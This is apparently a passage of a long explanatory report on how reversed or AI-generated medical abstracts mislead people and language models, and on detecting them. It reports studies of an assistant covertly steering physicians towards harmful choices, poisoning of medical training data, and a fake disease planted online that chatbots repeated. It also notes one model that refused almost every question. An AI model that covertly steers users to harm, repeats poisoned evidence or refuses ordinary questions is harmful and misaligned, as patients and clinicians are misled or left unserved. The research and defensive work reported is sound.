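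The urologists also rated the AI abstracts as no less credible than the human ones. They may have been right, because the models had been given the real results and told not to invent anything. According to Children's National's *Study finds difficulty distinguishing between human and AI-written abstracts*, researchers who ran a similar test with health professionals do not object to AI-written abstracts, as long as people can review and edit them. Readers who can recognise AI writing still can't tell from that whether an abstract reports the findings correctly, such as whether norvatrel raised or lowered hospital admissions.

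### False claims and the public

In an early study of the public, *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people true and false tweets about subjects such as vaccines and COVID-19. People wrote some of the tweets, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote the others. Participants recognised 92% of the false human tweets as false and 89% of GPT-3's. They recognised 72% of the true human tweets as true and 84% of GPT-3's. They couldn't tell which tweets were GPT-3's.

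GPT-3 was slightly better than people at misleading readers and clearly better at informing them. But readers caught about nine in ten of the false tweets, whether GPT-3 or a person wrote them, probably because they had already heard that vaccines don't cause autism. They wouldn't have that kind of background knowledge about an obscure drug trial.

People do worse when they have to judge unfamiliar medical advice. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants evaluated answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate. Participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They preferred the accurate AI answers to the doctors' and rated the inaccurate ones about the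 same as the doctors', so they may have noticed some difference in quality between accurate and inaccurate AI answers.

A persuasive explanation can make an error more harmful. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes an experiment led by Orson Xu in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to family doctors, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. On these figures, the explanations help laypeople on average only if the tool is right more than about 62% of the time.

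Researchers at the University of Georgia and Pennsylvania State University studied how a chatbot delivers false advice. A Russian news report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), describes their study, which appeared in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. The researchers told 477 American adults that they were testing a new health assistant called Aida, but everyone saw the same prepared conversation, which included false health claims. For some participants, Aida greeted them, made small talk, recalled earlier details and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if typing, while for others it did none of this.

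The chatty version made Aida seem less cold and mechanical, and people who saw it that way trusted its answers more, including the false ones. It didn't make Aida seem more accurate or objective. Because the study tested people's checking only with false information, it can't show whether friendliness makes them worse at telling true claims from false ones or just a little more trusting of everything.

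The researchers also varied whether people could check the information. A "check this information" button that didn't work made almost no difference to trust. People who completed a check trusted the information much less, but only 61 of the 122 participants who could choose whether to check did so. Asking patients to look up the original abstract would therefore not protect those who don't do it, even if the check itself worked perfectly.

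### Doctors reading abstracts

The best evidence that wording can change a doctor's view of a trial predates chatbots. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (2014), Boutron, Altman and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either a cancer abstract with spin or a version rewritten without it. Yun and colleagues later gave the study's 30 pairs of abstracts to language models.

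Spin raised the clinicians' ratings of the treatment by 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), a small effect. Clinicians also rated the trials with spun abstracts as less rigorous and were keener to read the full article. Some may have sensed that something was missing, and in practice reading the article might have corrected their first impression.

Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, summarises a newer study from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that tested outright falsehoods. Twenty doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read four abstracts generated by GPT-5 in its Thinking mode. Half of the abstracts contained accurate claims, and half contained deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors then stated whether they would act on each one:

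| | Would act | Would not act |
|---|---|---|
| True abstracts | 31 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| False abstracts | 23 of 40 | 17 of 40 |

The doctors would have acted on 78% of the true abstracts and 58% of the false ones. That gap of 20 percentage points is large enough to matter but very uncertain, and Yesil concludes that the doctors fell for false abstracts almost as often as they accepted true ones. The odds of acting on a true abstract were 2.55 times the odds of acting on a false one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 6.73, so the doctors may have had no ability to tell true from false, or a good deal of it. The interval matches what a standard formula gives for 80 independent ratings, but each doctor supplied four of them, so the real uncertainty may be different.

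If the percentages are about right, doctors' judgement is a weak filter. If 10 in every 1,000 abstracts a doctor reads are false, about 7 in every 1,000 the doctor acts on would be false. That share would be low mainly because few abstracts were false to begin with.

The doctors gave the true and false abstracts similar scores for accuracy (3.15 and 2.88), precision, structure and grammar. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out that the doctors saw a difference.

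### Misleading explanations for medical students

Medical students know more than most patients and less than most doctors. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 students who had not yet started their main clinical placements. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group got no help, another got correct AI explanations, and the last got explanations that argued for a particular wrong answer, often starting from accurate premises. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports the results:

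| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of errors that matched the misleading explanation's answer | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Both correct and misleading explanations made students more confident, even when their answers were wrong. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so they had no extra doubt about their wrong answers that might have led them to ask for help.

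On the questions with the most persuasive misleading explanations, 82% of students who were given the explanation chose the wrong answer it supported, compared with 18% of those who had no explanation. On questions with less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%.

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations did more harm than correct ones did good, but two features of the results make it risky to apply that conclusion elsewhere. First, students without help got only 21% of the questions right, when guessing among the five options would score 20%, so they had very little knowledge with which to resist a bad explanation. Second, the correct explanations helped surprisingly little. Students given misleading explanations chose the answer the explanation supported about 64% of the time (70% of the 91% of questions they got wrong), while students given correct explanations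 chose the correct answer only 23% of the time. That gap is hard to explain if both sets of explanations pointed to an answer equally plainly, so the asymmetry may partly reflect how the researchers wrote them.

*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026), an editorial on the trial, also stresses that the test was artificial and that nobody supervised the students. It contrasts the trial with a survey of 372 senior students who used AI for a year under experienced doctors. Students who engaged more with AI later reported understanding it better, and those who reported better understanding tended to rate their own critical thinking higher. Because these are self-assessments, they don't show that supervised students would catch more errors. Training may not be enough either. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback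 model* cites an earlier study in which medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy even after specific training.

### Doctors talking to an AI assistant

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect on doctors, from an experiment with live conversation. In it, 225 physicians from 42 countries made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment, with help from an AI model, in anonymised cases of severe brain injury or illness. Experts had agreed beforehand which choices were correct and which were harmful. The model had instructions to steer the physicians towards the correct choices in part of the experiment ("aligned") and towards the harmful ones in another part ("adversarial"). The physicians didn't know about these instructions.

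| | Aligned assistant | Adversarial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it and 49 reported something unusual. Only two physicians suspected that the assistant was systematically steering them.

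Barrit and colleagues tested conversations with an assistant rather than rewritten papers, so the 49% doesn't estimate how often doctors would act on altered research. An assistant can respond to a doctor's objections and build on earlier answers, which a reversed abstract can't do. A doctor can put an abstract aside and look for another study. The comparison was also with doctors using a helpful assistant, and doctors working alone might have made harmful decisions more than 2% of the time.

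In Orson Xu's experiment with skin conditions, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI tool was wrong, even when it gave a convincing explanation. Columbia DBMI attributes this to experience, since doctors can check an explanation against what they already know, while laypeople may treat the explanation itself as evidence. Medical students in the study deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* therefore reports a suggestion to have users commit to a first opinion before the tool shows its answer.

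The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. A mistaken tool offers a bad diagnosis and a reason for it, whereas the adversarial assistant pursued a harmful goal over a series of decisions. The medical problems also differed, and nobody has tested both kinds of AI error on the same doctors. Expertise probably protects doctors to the extent that they already know enough to recognise the error. Doctors have little prior knowledge of a new drug such as norvatrel, and the abstract may be their only source.

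### Why scientific style may make a false claim more believable

As described earlier, Malkoç argues that readers judge health claims by how professional they sound. This is reasonable when signs of competence, such as precise figures, technical terms and an orderly structure, take effort and training to produce. A language model can produce them as easily for a false finding as for a true one, so they no longer help readers tell the two apart.

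*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested one such sign, an equation. The experiment gave 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one of which had an extra sentence containing an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper and made no sense in the abstract. Readers tended to rate the research with the equation as higher quality, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. A scientific appearance can therefore raise people's opinion of research, at least when they don't understand the part that impresses them. The experiment did not measure whether readers believed a particular claim.

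The German study is weaker evidence about style. Its doctors gave higher scores for accuracy, precision and structure, but not grammar, to the abstracts they would act on, and Yesil infers that persuasiveness drove their decisions. But doctors would be expected to act on abstracts they consider accurate, and someone who believes an abstract may rate everything else about it more generously. The researchers didn't give some doctors a well-structured version and others a poorly structured version of the same claim, so the scores can't show that structure changed anyone's mind.

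Aida's small talk is nearly the opposite of academic prose, yet it was also associated with greater trust. The two results are compatible if different styles remove different reasons for doubt. A clinical tone may reassure readers who worry that the writer is ignorant, while a friendly one may reassure those who dislike taking advice from a machine. (Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* reports that models may also be swayed by an authoritative tone.) To measure how much academic style adds to trust, researchers would need to show readers a false finding and the true one, each in both academic and plain language. Without the true finding, they couldn't tell whether the style increases trust in everything or specifically in falsehoods.

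### Reversed abstracts and their originals

Few experiments have compared an altered abstract with its original. The neuroscientists in Luo and colleagues' study picked the genuine abstract about 63% of the time, less often than the wastewater experts described earlier. Both groups saw the two versions side by side, so they probably did better than readers who see a reversed abstract on its own.

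The COPD trial in JAMA comes closer to real conditions. Its reversed result stood until its own authors found the mistake. An editorial had praised the trial, which shows that specialists can read a reversed finding without noticing the error. However, one case can't give a detection rate, and readers had no correct version to compare it with.

It is harder to know what doctors would do with such an abstract. The German doctors reported what they intended to do, and the physicians in Barrit and colleagues' experiment made decisions about anonymised cases. On a ward, a doctor might look up the full paper, consult a guideline or ask a colleague, and a pharmacist might question the prescription. These checks would make false abstracts less harmful than the experiments suggest. But a tired doctor at the end of a shift may read less carefully than someone taking part in a study.

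A better experiment would randomly give each doctor either an original abstract or its reversal, without mentioning that some were false, and then ask how they would treat a described patient. With about 85 doctors in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap, as in the German study. The doctors should be free to search for other evidence, so researchers could see how many looked for the original and how many changed their minds after finding it. An invented drug would be safest, but doctors would have no original to find unless the researchers built a mock database. With a real drug, the researchers would have to tell every doctor the true result before the session ended.

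## What happens when AI systems read altered research

People often ask a chatbot about a treatment instead of reading the research, so it matters how the model behind the chatbot handles an altered abstract. The abstract can reach the model through retrieval or training.

In retrieval, the chatbot runs a search while answering a question about norvatrel and finds the altered abstract. The model's parameters stay the same, so the next answer may be right if the next search finds the original abstract.

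An altered abstract affects a model more slowly through training than through retrieval, and the effect lasts longer. Once a model has learned from the abstract, taking it off the web doesn't change the model. But developers train models on so much text that a single abstract normally has little influence, whereas in retrieval it may be the only document the model reads.

### Conclusions from reversed abstracts

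*MedMeta*, published in May 2026, tested what happens when every document a model receives is wrong. It uses 81 meta-analyses, which are reviews that pool the results of several studies. The researchers gave each model the title of a meta-analysis and the abstracts of the studies in it, typically 11, and asked for a conclusion. They then repeated the test with the findings in all the abstracts negated. Three AI systems acted as judges, comparing each conclusion with the published one and scoring it from 0 to 5:

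| Model | Title only | True abstracts | Reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.80 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.70 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 1.50 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek version | 1.30 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

True abstracts improved every model's conclusions, while reversed abstracts made them worse than they were with no abstracts. The researchers conclude that the models can't recognise and reject false evidence.

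The test doesn't quite support that. All the evidence was reversed, so a model that summarised it accurately would contradict the published conclusion and score badly. The researchers had also selected meta-analyses whose conclusions followed from the abstracts alone, so reversed abstracts should lead just as directly to reversed conclusions. The models had little else to rely on, since their low scores from the titles alone suggest that they often couldn't give the right answer without the abstracts. A model that flagged the abstracts as suspect might have scored badly too, because that answer wouldn't match the published conclusion.

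One weakness of the scores is that o4-mini, one of the three judges, was also one of the models under test. Nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or biohealth checked a sample of the judges' work, and their scores agreed fairly well with the judges' (correlations of 0.65 to 0.81). But the published comparison covers conclusions that models wrote from true abstracts or from their own knowledge, not from reversed abstracts.

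Irrelevant documents did much less damage than false ones. In another part of the test, the models worked from a search of 25,000 abstracts, of which 22,750 had nothing to do with the meta-analyses. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.17, almost the same as when it received only the right abstracts, partly because the search program filtered out much of the irrelevant material. The program would not filter out a reversed abstract, because it is still about the right drug and disease.

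A real search would be more likely to return a mix of true and reversed abstracts, which *MedMeta* didn't test. The damage from one reversed abstract would then depend on the number of trials. Suppose several equally large trials of norvatrel had each found a relative risk of death of 0.67, as in the earlier example. Reviewers could pool them by averaging the logarithms of their relative risks. If someone reversed one abstract out of eleven, the pooled relative risk would rise to 0.72, and norvatrel would still appear to save lives. With only two trials, the reversed result would exactly cancel the other, giving a relative risk of 1, or no effect. A language model doesn't follow this formula, so its conclusion could shift by more or less.

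*Faithfulness vs. Safety* draws on a collection of questions from Cochrane reviews, and 86% of the questions rest on three trials or fewer.

### Bowling balls and mustard gas as treatments

A model might be better at noticing false evidence when the evidence is absurd. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* tested this with MedCounterFact, a dataset of 809 items released in January 2026. It is based on 203 of the Cochrane questions and the trial reports that answered them. Each item replaces the real treatment in both the question and the reports, and leaves the rest unchanged. The replacement is a made-up word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment such as penicillin, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin.

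Nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, then had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or answer "uncertain". When the models saw only the question, they chose "uncertain" more often for the replacements than for the real treatments. When they also saw the trial reports, their answers were much the same for both, and it made little difference whether the replacement was penicillin or mustard gas.

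Telling the models to be sceptical helped a little. Even then, no model chose "uncertain" as much as 13 percentage points more often on average for the replacements than for the real treatments. Telling the models to answer as an experienced clinician made no difference. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and a model with extra medical training did no better either.

The models' written reasoning sometimes hinted that something was wrong, but usually explained it away. One model took "SIM card" to mean some kind of flat, possibly absorbable material. Another objected to cocaine as part of a treatment for HIV and questioned whether the article was reliable, but such objections were rare. When the treatment was a poison, up to 80% of the answers based on trial reports gave no sign that anything was wrong.

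The researchers also examined how Qwen 2.5, a small open-weight model, internally represented the word "toaster" as it read reports of trials in which the treatment was a toaster. After about six mentions, the representation resembled those of real treatments. This didn't happen when the researchers scattered the word through random sentences from medical trials. The consistent description of a toaster as a treatment therefore seems to have caused the change, though this evidence comes from only one word in one model.

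The researchers tried two remedies on two small models. One was the separate checking model described earlier. In the other, the model first answered from its own knowledge and then received that answer alongside the evidence. Both remedies made the models somewhat more likely to notice the problem, but the models still tended to follow the trial reports. The researchers think a real solution would require developers to change how they train models.

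### Following evidence and questioning it

The models may not have been wrong in all these cases. A strange name is no reason to distrust a trial, because every new drug has a name that existing models have never seen. "Norvatrel" and "blirbex" are equally unfamiliar to a model, and one that always answered "uncertain" for unfamiliar names would be useless for new drug research. Even mustard gas is less absurd than it sounds, because doctors began treating lymphoma with nitrogen mustard, a close chemical relative, in the 1940s.

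*Faithfulness vs. Safety* argues that current models trust their evidence too much, but it doesn't set a rule for when a model should stop trusting it. A model that rejected whatever contradicted its training would also reject genuine discoveries. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 abstracts have reversed findings, and that a well-informed reader would expect 95% of genuine findings. The model would correctly reject 95 of the reversed abstracts, but it would also reject 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Those 495 would be the most valuable because they report something new. The model would accept the other five reversed abstracts because their original findings were surprising, so the reversed versions look normal.

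The COPD trial in JAMA is a real example of the last kind, because its false result was the one most people would expect. A model that judged the two versions by plausibility would probably have chosen the false one.

Checking plausibility is even less useful for an obscure drug such as norvatrel, because the model has no expectation to compare the result with. Making models more sceptical would therefore help most with the falsehoods that people also spot most easily.

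A model can still report an abstract's findings while noting any reasons to doubt them. With the mustard gas trials, a good answer would give the reported result and then point out that mustard gas is a poison and that the reports need checking. This keeps the surprising finding available without presenting it as established. MedCounterFact's multiple-choice format had no option for such an answer, but the models rarely expressed doubt even when they could answer in their own words. As with spin, a model that can identify a problem when asked may not mention it unprompted.

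### False advice in hospital notes and on social media

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, asked models whether three kinds of text contained anything medically incorrect or made up. Their study, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. Physicians also picked 140 examples of misinformation from social media and checked a set of simulated cases that contained false claims.

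Accounts of the study's size differ. A commentary from the journal, reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions nine models and more than a million prompts.

Overall, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims, according to Khaleej Times. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives rates of 46.1% for the hospital notes and 8.9% for the social media posts. Rates also varied widely between models: GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, and the highest rate was 63.6%. One medical model accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

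Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between the hospital notes and social media fits this explanation, but the claims also differed. The social media posts contained common rumours, such as the supposed benefits of putting garlic in the rectum, and the models' training data probably included text debunking them. The hospital notes contained invented and often mild falsehoods, such as advice to drink cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed gullet. The models could have accepted more of the claims in the hospital notes simply because their training data contained less about them.

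The simulated cases are also evidence against explaining the results by style alone, because they were realistic clinical scenarios and the models accepted few of the false claims in them. To separate the effects of style and content, researchers would need to put the same false claim in a hospital note and in a social media post. Both explanations predict that a model would tend to accept a reversed abstract, which has a professional style and makes a claim the model may know nothing about.

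The study has clearer evidence about explicit appeals to authority, because the researchers presented the same claims with different endorsements. Models were more likely to accept a claim when it was attributed to an experienced senior clinician. Saying that many people supported the claim cut the acceptance rate from nearly a third to about an eighth, perhaps because models have learned to associate such phrases with rumours.

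Model size mattered more here than in MedCounterFact. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. The different tasks may explain this. Larger models generally know more, which helps when the task is to find errors. In MedCounterFact, models were asked what the trials had found, which they could answer without considering whether the trials were believable.

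Developers have since released several generations of models, so none of these percentages describes the best systems of late 2026. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) tests some later models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with different amounts of reasoning. The difficulty with obscure findings will probably remain as models improve, because even a very capable model can't determine the actual result of an unfamiliar trial without finding another source.

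### False medical text in training data

The training route is harder to study because researchers can't remove a document from a finished commercial model and see what changes. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation instead. It found that models were more likely to repeat medical errors when misinformation made up just 0.001% of their training tokens. Modern training sets are so large that even this share is far more text than one altered abstract.

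The affected models did as well as unaffected ones on the standard tests of medical knowledge, so a hospital that chose a model by its exam scores would have had no warning. Similarly, in the "Bag of Lies" experiment, false COVID-19 texts didn't lower BERT's score on a fact-checking test. Neither study's test scores showed whether the model had picked up false information, though only Alber and colleagues also checked what the models wrote.

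They also built a filter that compares a model's output with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply that about 80% of the passages it flagged were harmful and the rest were false alarms. The filter can't check a finding about a drug that isn't in the database.

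### A disease that never existed

The best-known case of false papers reaching chatbots involves an invented disease. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up "bixonimania", a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before other experts have reviewed them).

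Anyone who read the preprints would have known they were a joke. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the text stated that the entire paper was made up. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström tells Feltman that the preprints also thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and listed funding from the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

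In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were responses to direct questions about bixonimania, which made it easy for a chatbot to find the fake material and repeat it. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and said she spent a lot of time at a screen.

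Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show how text from the web gets into training data, but she notes that chatbots can also search the web. The dates suggest that the early answers came from searches. The first blog post appeared in March 2024 and the first preprint in late April, and developers usually need months to train and release a model. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), can't have influenced the April answers, because the server posted it on 6 May. Later answers could have come from training data or from searches.

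People missed the jokes too. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the preprints as a source on the condition, and the journal later retracted the paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made bixonimania look more credible to the models, though nobody has measured its effect. The server didn't withdraw the second preprint until 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it and a few days after *Nature* reported the hoax.

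By March 2026, chatbots had become more cautious but were still inconsistent. *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026), an article on the website of the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, reports that ChatGPT called bixonimania "likely a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but days later described it as a proposed new type of dark discolouration around the eyes. Copilot said that it wasn't a widely recognised diagnosis but cited articles as evidence that it existed. Correct answers since then are weak evidence of the models' judgement, because a search for "bixonimania" now finds articles about the hoax.

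The case shows that a few fake documents can affect what chatbots tell people. How often this happens is unclear, because the published accounts don't include the number of questions the team asked or the share of answers that mentioned the disease. Bixonimania also had an advantage over a reversed abstract, because no genuine research on it existed when the team invented the name, so every document a search could find was fake. Someone who searches for norvatrel might find the original abstract as well as the altered one. But a reversed abstract has its own advantages, since it contains no jokes and describes a trial that really took place.

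Chatbots can also find poor sources that nobody planted to deceive them. In November 2026, Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) described a test of six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers asked them common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, for which some private clinics offer stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. This suggests that chatbots in late 2026 still don't reliably exclude weak sources, though the study didn't involve altered research.

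## Detecting a reversed claim

Journals, search engines and chatbot developers could screen abstracts for reversed findings before readers or models rely on them. The quickest methods examine only the abstract, but its writing style is a poor indicator of whether its claims are true. Comparing the abstract with the original paper takes more work, but it is the only reliable way to establish which treatment did better.

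### Machine-written text and false text

Detectors of AI writing look for word choices and patterns typical of language models. Nakajima and Mizuno tested such detectors in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), using 4,000 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2018 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce each abstract to its key points and rewrite it from those points. Then they trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals, and set each detector to mistakenly flag about 1% of human-written abstracts.

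Detectors trained on a given model's rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of them. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually worked on its next one, but they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a recent model from Meta. Running all 23 detectors together caught at least 98.6% of every model's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts.

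Pangram, a commercial detector that some journals and conferences use, flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. It missed more rewrites in the health sciences (45.2%) than in any other field. Pangram's developer retired the tested version in September 2026, so the current one may do better or worse.

Recognising AI writing is different from recognising a reversed finding, both for programs and for human readers. The models in this experiment were not instructed to change any findings, so correctly detected AI text was usually a faithful paraphrase.

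Honest use of AI is also too common for AI authorship to be a useful warning sign. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that language models had modified at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. In a representative sample of 10,000 of those abstracts, a perfect detector of AI-modified text would flag at least 1,350. If 100 of the flagged abstracts had reversed findings, more than nine in ten flags would still fall on abstracts whose findings were not reversed.

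### Looking for the style of falsehood

Some researchers have tried to detect falsehoods from the writing. *Detecting science-based health disinformation* (2023) describes programs trained to pick out false statements, which people had created by altering text from the abstracts of COVID-19 papers in controlled ways. Measures of readability and text quality worked better than embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. People may leave traces when they tamper with a sentence, for instance by making it clumsier.

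A language model may not leave the same traces. In Gevers and Daelemans's collection, the faithful paraphrases were easier to read than the false texts, so a program that flagged everything above a certain readability score would flag more of the faithful paraphrases than of the false texts.

In *Four Shades of Life Sciences*, Seidlmayer, Galke and Förstner (2025) report much better results, but for a different task. They collected 2,603 texts on 14 health and life-science topics and sorted them into scientific papers, popular health articles, papers on alternative medicine, and disinformation. BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, reached an F1 score of almost 99% at telling the four apart. A much simpler program based on word frequencies reached at least 97%.

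The disinformation came from websites that experts regard as sources of false health information, such as Mercola.com and NaturalNews. The researchers labelled each text by its source and didn't check its individual claims. Words such as "your" and "doctors" pointed towards disinformation, while "patients", "trial" and "et al" pointed towards science. A reversed norvatrel abstract would still contain words like "patients" and "trial", so the program would probably class it as scientific and miss the reversed finding.

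The program may also have learned to recognise particular websites. Its F1 score for disinformation was 83% on a test that included three topics it hadn't seen in training, compared with 89% on familiar topics. But these texts came from the same sources as the rest. Seidlmayer and colleagues recommend testing it on entirely different sources and warn against judging an article by its style alone.

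In a 2023 experiment, Chen and Shu found that a change of style can make false news harder to recognise. They asked ten people recruited online to judge whether news items were factual. The participants recognised 40.7% of false stories written by humans, but only 24.2% when ChatGPT had rewritten such stories to sound more convincing while keeping their content. A plain paraphrase made little difference (38.4%). The machine-written versions could also be harder for automatic detectors to catch.

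The stories came from a political fact-checking site, and the percentages don't show how often participants rejected true stories, so we can't infer much about medical abstracts from the exact figures. But the comparison kept the false content the same, so the drop probably came from the writing, which anyone with access to a model can change.

### Why similar texts can have opposite meanings

If the original abstract is available, a program can measure how similar the new version is to it. The usual method turns each text into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and calculates the **cosine similarity** between the two:

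cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies each number in one vector by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, each of which is the square root of the sum of that vector's squared numbers. With word counts, the fraction ranges from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions.

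Here are the word counts for a finding, its reversal and an honest paraphrase:

| Word | Drug A reduced deaths more than drug B | Drug B reduced deaths more than drug A | Deaths fell further with drug A than with drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| than | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| reduced | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| more | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fell | 0 | 0 | 1 |
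| further | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| with | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Similarity to the first sentence** | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |

Swapping the drugs doesn't change any of the counts. For the reversal, the numerator is 10 and the denominator is √10 × √10, so the similarity is exactly 1. For the paraphrase, the numerator is 8 and the denominator is √10 × √14, or about 11.8, so the similarity is about 0.68. A program that accepted only scores above 0.9 would accept the reversed finding and reject the accurate paraphrase.

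Modern embeddings partly solve this problem. Embedding models take word order and context into account, so the two versions with swapped drugs no longer get identical vectors. They can also place "fell further" close to "reduced more", which raises the score of the accurate paraphrase. But developers generally train these models to put texts on the same subject close together, and a reversed abstract has the same subject as the original, so changing one verb among 250 words is unlikely to move the vector far.

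In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) examined this weakness in systems that search for biomedical evidence against a claim. They argue that these systems should give more weight to exact wording, and their system came second at finding contradictory evidence in a 2025 biomedical search competition. Systems should therefore use embeddings to find the right paper and a different method to judge which way its result went.

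### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that someone built a much better detector, one that caught 90% of reversed abstracts (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 95% of genuine ones (its specificity). If 100 of 10,000 abstracts were reversed, these would be the results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

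Suppose a detector checks 10,000 abstracts, of which 100 are reversed. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine abstracts, only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, would be right. The share is this low because there are 99 times as many genuine abstracts as reversed ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 were reversed, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right when 100 are reversed, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of genuine abstracts.

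A detector like this could still save a lot of work. A reviewer who read the 585 flagged abstracts would find 90 of the 100 reversed ones without reading the other 9,415. But it would be reckless to delete papers or accuse researchers because of a flag that is wrong 85% of the time.

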